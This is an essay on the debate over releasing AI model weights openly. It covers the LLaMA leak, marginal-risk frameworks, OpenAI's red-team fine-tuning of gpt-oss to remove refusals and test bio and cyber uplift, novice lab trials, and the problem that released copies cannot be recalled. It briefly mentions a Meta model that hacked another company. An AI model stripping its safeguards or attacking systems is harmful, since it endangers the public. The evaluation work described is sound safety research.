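# The argument that current AI models are safe enough to release openly

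## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the argument drawn from it

AI companies disagree about whether to publish their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most advanced models on their own servers and sell access to them. Meta, the company behind Facebook, and a number of Chinese developers have put models online for anyone to download. Opponents of publication worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments will use such models to cause serious harm. A common answer is that today's models are too weak to add much to the risk of catastrophe, so developers can publish them now, even if later ones prove too dangerous to publish. This argument appeals to people partly because someone put Meta's language model LLaMA on the open internet without Meta's permission in March 2023, and no catastrophe followed.

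### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A large language model continues text. It converts the words so far into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next word. The model weights are the learned numbers used in the multiplications. During training, a computer gradually adjusts billions of weights over an enormous amount of text until the predictions are good. Training takes a great deal of money and hardware, but it produces a set of files, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without repeating the training.

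Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and never get the model's files. The developer can watch for abuse, filter answers, ban accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that people can then inspect and modify the model instead of reaching it only through the company's own products.

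Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware needs no permission and leaves no record with the developer. This helps hospitals that want to keep patient notes on site and researchers who want to study the model's internals, but it also helps fraudsters. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, costs far less than training one from scratch, and it can add abilities or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Filters and account bans, the other usual safeguards, depend on a service that somebody controls, so they do not carry over to downloaded copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

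Meta's staff usually call openly released models "open source." Strictly, the term means more than available weights, and many open-weight models come without their training data.

### The leak

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, saying that outside study would help reduce bias, toxicity and misinformation. The Decoder reported that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's larger 2020 model, and was said to match PaLM, which Google was holding back partly for security reasons.

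Meta's restriction on who could download LLaMA lasted about a week. On 3 March, a torrent of the files, a link for downloading them from other users' computers, appeared on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The files contained a family of models, the largest with 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A single approved recipient can defeat this kind of restriction by passing the files on. The Decoder also reported that commenters on Reddit said Meta had asked little before granting access.

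Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, immediately warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that advocates of open research instead hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices. The Decoder treated the leak as a kind of experiment that would show whether OpenAI's fears about releasing models had been justified.

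On 6 June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they charged that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment, although it should have known that the files would spread. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA agreed, to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and begs for money. The senators granted that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that open models keep a few large firms from dominating the field. However, they worried that a developer can update a closed model when abuse appears but cannot take a published one back from bad actors. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for when a model is too capable to publish.

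Three months after the leak, the senators could point to little misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. A team at Stanford University had built a chatbot, Alpaca, from LLaMA and soon took it down because it gave false and troubling answers, which is more a defect than a misuse. The worse examples in the letter involved other systems. People had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes, and ChatGPT, a closed model, to create malware and phishing campaigns.

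People would have noticed a catastrophe, but small harms from the leak are hard to count. A phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and a downloaded model does not send usage data to anyone, so the spam that Ladish predicted could have grown a good deal without anyone tracing it to LLaMA.

### The argument, step by step

Put together from what Meta's people have said and from the episode itself, the argument runs as follows.

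1. Current models cannot do much harm beyond what people can already do without them.
2. A capable model has been loose since March 2023, and no disaster followed.
3. So developers may release models of this kind now.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, stated the first premise most bluntly. In July 2023, the day after Meta announced that LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, would be free for research and commercial use, he told BBC radio that warnings of existential risk were about models that did not yet exist. He said the models Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid", according to *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023) in The Irish Times. Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, had likened the release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this hyperbole and added that firms were already publishing models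 all the time. This second point concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Researchers developed that idea into a framework in 2024.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the reasons in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He cited a study by RAND, a US research institute, which by his summary found that current systems do not make it easier to devise a biological weapon, because a system trained on public text mostly repeats it and anyone can find the same text through Google. Zuckerberg proposed a similar test in his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which starts with whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than a quick web search does.

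LeCun's second reason was about hardware. He told Wired in December 2023, in remarks that Business Insider reported, that terrorists would need 2,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) in a place nobody could detect, along with money and talent. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because training is the step that requires that many chips, and users of published weights can skip it.

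Meta's statements give less support to the second premise. Company executives said in December 2023 that sharing AI technology had brought no major drawbacks, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology*. But they were referring to a few months of releases, and LeCun's remark on that occasion was about commercial drawbacks. He and Clegg argued mostly from how the models work. The inference from the lack of visible harm came more from observers who had framed the leak as a test.

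The argument's defenders limit its conclusion to current models. "Future systems are a different story," LeCun told TIME. Four months earlier, he had told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the case for openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open" (*Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The argument therefore justifies releases only one generation at a time, and its first premise must be checked again for each.

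### Arguments for openness that do not need weak models

Zuckerberg and LeCun have other reasons for openness that would still apply if models turned out to be dangerous. LeCun told the senators that people who build on an open model can fix its weaknesses. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, argued that American companies should set the standard the world uses, and warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. LeCun's favourite argument, which he was still making in 2026, is about culture and democracy. He says that if AI assistants come to supply most of what people read, a handful of companies should not own all of them, for the same reason that a country needs more than one newspaper.

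LeCun gave this reason for answering yes when TIME asked whether Meta's approach would stay appropriate as its systems neared human-level intelligence. He also argued that open research lets everyone progress faster, which keeps the well-meaning majority ahead of the bad actors.

The argument from power gets stronger as models improve, because more depends on who controls them. But it cannot show that a release is safe. It gives a benefit to weigh against the risk, and a reader who accepts it still needs to know how large the risk is. Someone who first says that the models are harmless and then says that concentrated power is worse has moved from denying the risk to arguing that it is worth taking.

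### Where Meta and LeCun stand now

Meta has not been consistent about open release. LeCun says in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that the company's leaders debated week after week whether to open Llama 2, that he and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, pressed for release, and that Zuckerberg decided in their favour. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta broke with the Llama line in April 2026 by launching its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed one, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

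In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume open releases and that its independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta released the weights of a large model on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework for severe risks. Meta has not committed to releasing all its models openly. In September it would not say whether it would release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

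The reasoning has also moved away from calling the models "quite stupid". In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years and calls balance of power the foundation of safety. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. Meta sets thresholds for release and gives a board a say over them, so it no longer assumes its models are harmless.

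LeCun has left Meta, unhappy that the company had moved his research group onto short-term projects and was talking about restricting publications. He now works at his own company, AMI Labs, on AI that can deal with the physical world. He also promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model across many countries.

LeCun's view of the danger has changed much less than Meta's. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he compared restrictions on models to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. He dismissed doomsday scenarios, saying that email had also brought spam and scams, and people had fixed those. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and language models "not very smart", except in coding and mathematics.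 The coding exception matters because breaking into computers largely involves code. So even on his account, the first premise is weakest in a field where an attacker can do damage from a distance.

### How much three quiet years prove

Suppose releasing a model creates a fixed, independent chance *p* of disaster each year. The probability of no disaster in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% a year, the probability of three years without a disaster is 0.95³, or about 86%, and at 50% a year it is 12.5%.

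| Yearly chance of disaster | Probability of 3 quiet years | Probability of 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The absence of a catastrophe since the leak is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that one would follow within a year or two, but weak evidence against a yearly risk of 5%. Someone who in March 2023 thought it equally likely that LLaMA carried no risk of catastrophe and that it carried a 5% yearly risk should, after three years without one, put the probability of the harmless view at only 54%. If the yearly risk were 5%, it would take 59 years for the chance of having seen no catastrophe to fall below one in twenty. A 5% yearly risk is still high for a catastrophe, since it adds up to about one chance in seven over three years.

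Most of the prominent warnings in 2023 were about harms short of catastrophe. Ladish wrote about phishing, and the senators about fraud, malware and harassment. The absence of a disaster is therefore not evidence for or against their warnings.

A defender can reply that developers have released many other models since LLaMA. If each carried an independent 5% risk a year, there would be only a 21% chance that ten models went three years without an incident, so the absence of incidents does lower the plausible risk per model. But the risks are not independent. Someone planning an attack needs only one model and will presumably take the best one available, so the lack of incidents involving weaker models adds little evidence.

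The bigger difficulty is that the leaked model was much weaker than later ones. LLaMA roughly matched GPT-3. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta built it for long, multi-step software tasks. In Meta's own trials, it fixed bugs in a real iPhone app, added features and produced the full build. It did this on desktop hardware, and two Apple computers can hold the whole model, which greatly weakens the point about 2,000 hidden GPUs. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks it first among American open models but behind the best Chinese ones.

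The years without serious harm from LLaMA are evidence only about models as weak as LLaMA. A model that can do things LLaMA could not has a track record that starts on the day of its release. For the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, including the Chinese GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking ability, that record is only a few months long.

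## The marginal-risk paper of 2024

A new model has no track record, so judging whether it is safe to publish means estimating the risk in advance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, the idea behind Clegg's remark that other firms were already publishing models. Its 25 authors include academics at Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with a stake in open models.

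The paper starts from five properties that separate open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater freedom to customise, the ability to run them on one's own machines, no way to withdraw copies, and no way for the developer to monitor or moderate use. It qualifies the last, because companies that host open models for customers know which ones they are running and could help with monitoring.

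The authors trace the benefits of openness, such as independent research and competition, to the same properties. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards fail too. If a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can use it to remove the safeguards.

### The six steps, applied to software flaws

The paper adapts its framework from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor considers one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

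1. Identify the threat. The assessor must name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be, since a lone hacker and a government have different resources. In the example, attackers of every size use AI to search code for flaws.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
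3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything. They scan their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. The assessor must show that open models add something that existing tools do not supply and existing defences do not stop. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a developer can hardly tell an attacker's request to find bugs from a defender's. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a piece of real code.
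5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, will invest in using them, and will not see the balance between attack and defence change dramatically as models improve.

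The authors therefore judged the marginal risk of open models in vulnerability detection to be low in early 2024. This judgment does not cover writing malware, which they say needs its own analysis, and it depends on an assumption about future models that a strong enough release could prove wrong. An open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would require a new assessment.

### Faked intimate images

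The paper reaches the opposite conclusion in its other worked example, fake sexual images of real people. People were making these images long before modern AI, first with Photoshop and then with simpler face-swapping programs. One bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models made the problem worse because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no technical skill. Users can easily get around the safeguards on an open model, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

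The paper most often associated with the case for open release also documents a serious harm that open release had already made worse. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk here and that defence looks hard. Better safeguards on future models would not help much, because people would keep using the old ones. They think platforms and governments can still act against the images and against models tailored to make them.

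### What earlier studies had left out

The authors then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models. They marked each of the six steps as fully addressed, partly addressed or absent.

| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | Other steps absent |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Absent | Existing defences, assumptions |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Existing risk, assumptions |
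| Disinformation | Absent | Existing defences |
| Biological attacks | Absent | Existing risk, ease of defence, assumptions |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | None |
| Faked intimate images | Partial | Existing defences, assumptions |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | None |

Only the study of child abuse material completed every step. Its researchers measured how rare computer-generated images had been on the relevant forums and showed that most of these images came from Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of models. The biology study did not compare what a model could tell a would-be attacker with what they could find online. For cyberattacks, the authors scored a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which described the threat only in broad terms.

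These scores are a little harsh, since the paper included studies that discussed openness, whether or not the researchers had set out to compare open models with anything. A gap means that the study alone cannot show that open models increased the risk, but the paper acknowledges that it does not make the study wrong.

### What the paper concludes

The paper found current research "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models relative to existing technology across several kinds of misuse. It adds that its framework helps explain why the marginal risk is low in some cases.

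That does not mean current models are safe, because a risk that nobody has measured properly could be high or low. A low marginal risk also does not imply a low total risk. If closed models have already made some attack easy, an open model of the same ability adds little to the existing danger. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, took them to be calling the risk low. They replied that "marginal" meant only "compared to closed models and other technology", and agreed that people should assess the risk proactively.

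Both sides can accept the framework and still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues say policymakers can consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty, if it shows that the marginal risk is significant. This makes release the default. Someone more worried about catastrophe could keep all six steps but ask the developer to complete them, with a reassuring result, before releasing a model.

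The paper makes no guarantees about future models. It expects marginal risk to change as models and defences improve, and offers its framework as a way to check for such changes. It acknowledges that the framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of and has no procedure for weighing risks against benefits, so it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model. The analysis excludes scenarios in which AI takes over.

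*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses the comparison with existing tools but notes that most evaluations still do not make it systematically.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did make such a comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually tested whether the released version of a model refused dangerous requests. Such tests are a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because an attacker can change the model. So the team, all OpenAI staff, played the part of an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

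The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to web search, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into practice systems. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

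OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second question is about marginal risk, because the "High" threshold doesn't depend on what other companies publish.

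In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. The retrained model was generally the strongest open model in the comparison. But when the team tested gpt-oss as released and without web search, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. Even the retrained version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in lab procedures.

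In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training barely helped. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but it would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

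OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" and added little to the risk. The team did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, but this does not weaken the conclusion, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other gaps in the testing do weaken it. The team used fairly simple tools to run the models, had no real undiscovered software flaws in its training set, and did not try putting back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It also tested the models by themselves and did not measure how much they helped people. Attackers will also be able to apply better training methods to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

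Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged the release by its own rules, without outside oversight. It adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. OpenAI's test is still much better evidence than the uneventful years after LLaMA's release, because it measured the model the company was about to release.

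### Trials with novices in biology

A direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people AI, give others only the internet, and see who gets further. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, two studies had found that language models gave no significant advantage in gathering information for a biological attack. One came from RAND, whose work LeCun had also cited. But Kapoor's group noted that information might not be the main obstacle. Lab work also takes practical skill, which studies of information gathering do not test.

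*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of that skill so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no lab experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading closed models with safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

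Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

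The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that it cannot rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The result was surprising because o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI. The gap between test scores and lab results could mean that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier, or that the models gave novices bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found support for the second explanation in the participants' notebooks and chat logs. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing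 the right materials for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

AI already helps a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting full use out of them.

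The reassuring lab result therefore applies to models more than a year old, and the trial would need to be repeated before the result could be applied to newer ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a larger, fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

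### The moving baseline

The participants without AI had roughly the tools available before chatbots. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with other recent models, and the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss. If each of ten releases adds 3% to the risk that existed just before it, each one looks harmless, but together they increase the original risk by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). After 24 such releases, the risk has doubled.

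*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection most directly. A developer can measure risk against a world without modern AI, or against one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each model may appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) credits Alaga and Chen with the same warning, that risk could rise gradually across the industry undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the warning to open-weight models and calls judging each release against the last one a "slippery slope".

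Some companies have written this kind of comparison into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes safety policies that let a company weaken its own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* compares such reasoning to the excuse that everyone else is doing it.

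Defenders of marginal risk can fairly reply that, for a single decision, withholding a model prevents very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. Williams and colleagues themselves call the focus on marginal risk generally sensible. The 34% figure also assumes that defences stay the same, whereas the fifth step of the 2024 framework requires the assessor to consider how they will improve. A percentage also means little without the size of the original risk. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so assessors should state the increase in absolute terms against a clearly defined baseline.

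To limit risk over the long run, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of tolerable risk. It adds that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own results are noisy and warn that a series of open releases could reach the "High" level without any single one making a clear jump.

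A fixed limit makes the framework workable, but it rules out the easiest version of the argument for releasing now. Clegg pointed out that other firms were already publishing models, but that doesn't show how close all those releases together have come to the limit. A developer who relies on a fixed limit also has to stop before crossing it, because nobody can withdraw earlier releases to bring the total risk back down.

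## The GovAI report of 2023 on releases that cannot be undone

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the GovAI report that Kapoor and colleagues scored on cyberattacks, gives the permanence of a release as one reason for caution. In it, about 25 researchers asked when developers should publish a model's weights and when they should share the model some other way. They thought open release had brought large net benefits so far, but they warned about models they expected soon.

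### Which models the warning covers

The authors define a highly capable foundation model as a general-purpose model that does well across a broad range of intellectual tasks, often matching or beating a person. They avoid the more common term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still be dangerous. They are concerned with extreme dangers, such as helping non-experts obtain biological weapons or helping attackers take down a power grid.

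The GovAI report of 2023 says that the models of that year were arguably not yet too risky to release openly. A footnote to its recommendations adds that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and makes no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere, the report calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough. The two passages are consistent only if the second is advice to prepare, not a forecast. Anthropic came closest to a forecast when it said in 2023 that models without safeguards might seriously help someone misuse biology within two to three years. The trial with lab novices in the summer of 2025, near the start of that period, found no clear benefit, though models have improved since.

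So Clegg and LeCun, who defended the release of the models of their day, were not contradicting the report. In July 2024 its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, signed a joint statement with experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. They called this judgment tentative because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall impact. They also wanted "precautionary friction" before the release of some future models and perhaps a few current ones.

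What remains in dispute is whether releasing harmless models now makes it harder to deal with dangerous ones later.

### Other ways to get the benefits

Most of the report is about the benefits of openness and how far they depend on published weights. One benefit is outside testing. Some problems appear only when testers can modify a model, but a developer can give that access to auditors and selected researchers without giving it to everyone. The developer can also pay the public to report failures. OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of ChatGPT's failures and received more than 1,500 submissions, although the submissions seemed to reveal little that its own testers had missed.

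Openness also speeds up progress, mainly by letting people adapt a model to new uses. It helps cutting-edge research less, because training a leading model already cost $10 million to $100 million in 2023. Openness spreads control over AI only partly. Outside developers gain a say in how people use a model, but the original company can absorb their improvements and hire the best developers. The general public gains almost no influence over what companies release, so the authors suggest citizens' assemblies, more democratic company boards and regulation.

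These substitutes have their own faults. A company that picks its auditors can pick friendly ones, and models released only to vetted users can leak, as LLaMA did. Seger told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that other arrangements could preserve the vast majority of the benefit to safety research. She admitted that they take more money and organisation, whereas "open-sourcing is the easy option." Filan was less sure about research into how models work internally, where having a large model on one's own computer can matter a good deal, and neither had measurements to settle the question.

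The report ends with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to publish, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks before each release, including what others could do by altering the model.
3. They should consider less risky ways of sharing it.
4. Industry, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on when to release which components, such as weights, code and training data.
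5. Governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high, through liability, licences or fines.

The authors say "at least at first" because they expect some models to become safe to publish once society has better defences. They also concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A government can make a company withdraw a closed model. Stanford's HAI institute reports that the US government forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. Such an order would not work on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

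Patching fails for a similar reason. Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, and a developer who publishes a safer version can't make them switch. Seger and colleagues point out that the incentives differ from those for ordinary software. Ordinary software updates protect users or add features, and many people still don't install them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

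Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software helps defenders more than attackers, because more people find and fix the flaws. The report answers with questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about whether attackers would have found the information anyway, how many people will work on a defence, how well it will work, and how easily it will spread. By these criteria, the case for publishing software is strong, since attackers find bugs without help and a patch usually fixes the flaw completely. The case for publishing AI models is weaker, because researchers often can't tell why a model misbehaves and their fixes are partial. The report calls this conclusion tentative, and it applies mainly to flaws in the models themselves. A model that finds flaws in other people's software may still help defenders, as Kapoor and colleagues argued.

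A better reply is to judge each model as it comes. Nobody needs to recall a harmless model, and LLaMA has not become a weapon just because it can't be recalled. A mistake can do more harm when a release can't be undone, which is a reason to test an open model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss and to require a wider margin of safety than for a closed one. A model that passes need not be withheld, provided that the test result will stay valid for as long as people have copies.

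### Abilities that arrive after release

Test results may become outdated after a model is released. Seger and colleagues note that users sometimes find new abilities in a model many months after its release. Outside developers also connect models to tools. AutoGPT, for instance, let OpenAI's models, which otherwise answered one prompt at a time, pursue a goal through many steps on their own.

Training methods improve too. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which Llama 3.1 was not built to do. By February 2025, a public collection of only about 1,000 worked solutions could teach an existing model to reason this way, so anyone with a copy of Llama could add the ability very cheaply. Even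 a careful tester in July 2024 would have missed this, because the method was not yet available.

The upgraded Llama added almost nothing to what people could already do, because R1 was itself open and much cheaper to run. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, the upgraded Llama would have become the most capable open reasoning model, more than six months after Meta decided to release Llama.

The usual reply is that closed models reach new abilities first, which gives people warning. This warning helps with models that developers have not yet published, but much less with copies already on people's computers, which may gain the same ability as soon as someone works out the method. Defenders can still use the warning to prepare, but developers cannot undo the release.

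A developer can allow for this by assuming that its model will get better and publishing only if the test results fall well short of the danger level, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Regulators could instead go by a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Later methods cannot alter these, but the danger associated with a given size changes over time. For example, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on a number of tests.

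This objection weakens the argument for releasing now more than permanence alone does, because it applies even to a model that was safe when its developer tested it.

### Habits that are hard to break

Critics also worry about precedent. Many AI researchers publish their work as a matter of principle, a custom they adopted from open-source software. Each harmless release adds people who depend on this custom, so a limit that would have met little resistance in 2023 may meet strong resistance by the time a dangerous model arrives.

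Individual companies have changed their release policies quite easily. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after three years of open releases, and Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a growing number of companies published some models and withheld others.

The industry as a whole may find it harder to change course. Stanford HAI reports that when the US government was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models in 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned it against "premature restrictions" in an open letter. Governments have also come to rely on open models. In a contribution to a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, Ukraine's government wrote that it built its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because it wanted to own what it adapted.

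This shows that open models have many supporters, but it doesn't show that those supporters would ignore clear evidence of danger. They may also be right that restrictions would be premature. A developer can set a better precedent by stating before each release which test results would stop the release. The objection therefore applies mostly to releases without such a test.

### Monitoring, and how much time it leaves

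President Biden ordered NTIA to write its report, and the agency received 332 public comments. In July 2024 it concluded that there was too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It proposed imposing no restrictions yet but keeping the option open.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act when a risk crosses one. The government could ban the publication of certain weights or act elsewhere, such as by controlling the physical materials for a weapon. Closed models would provide early warning. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open one matching it. *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports a British government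 estimate that this gap was four to seven months for hacking ability.

That leaves the government little time to notice the ability in a closed model, agree that it is dangerous and bring a rule into force before someone publishes a matching open model. NTIA admitted that the United States could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

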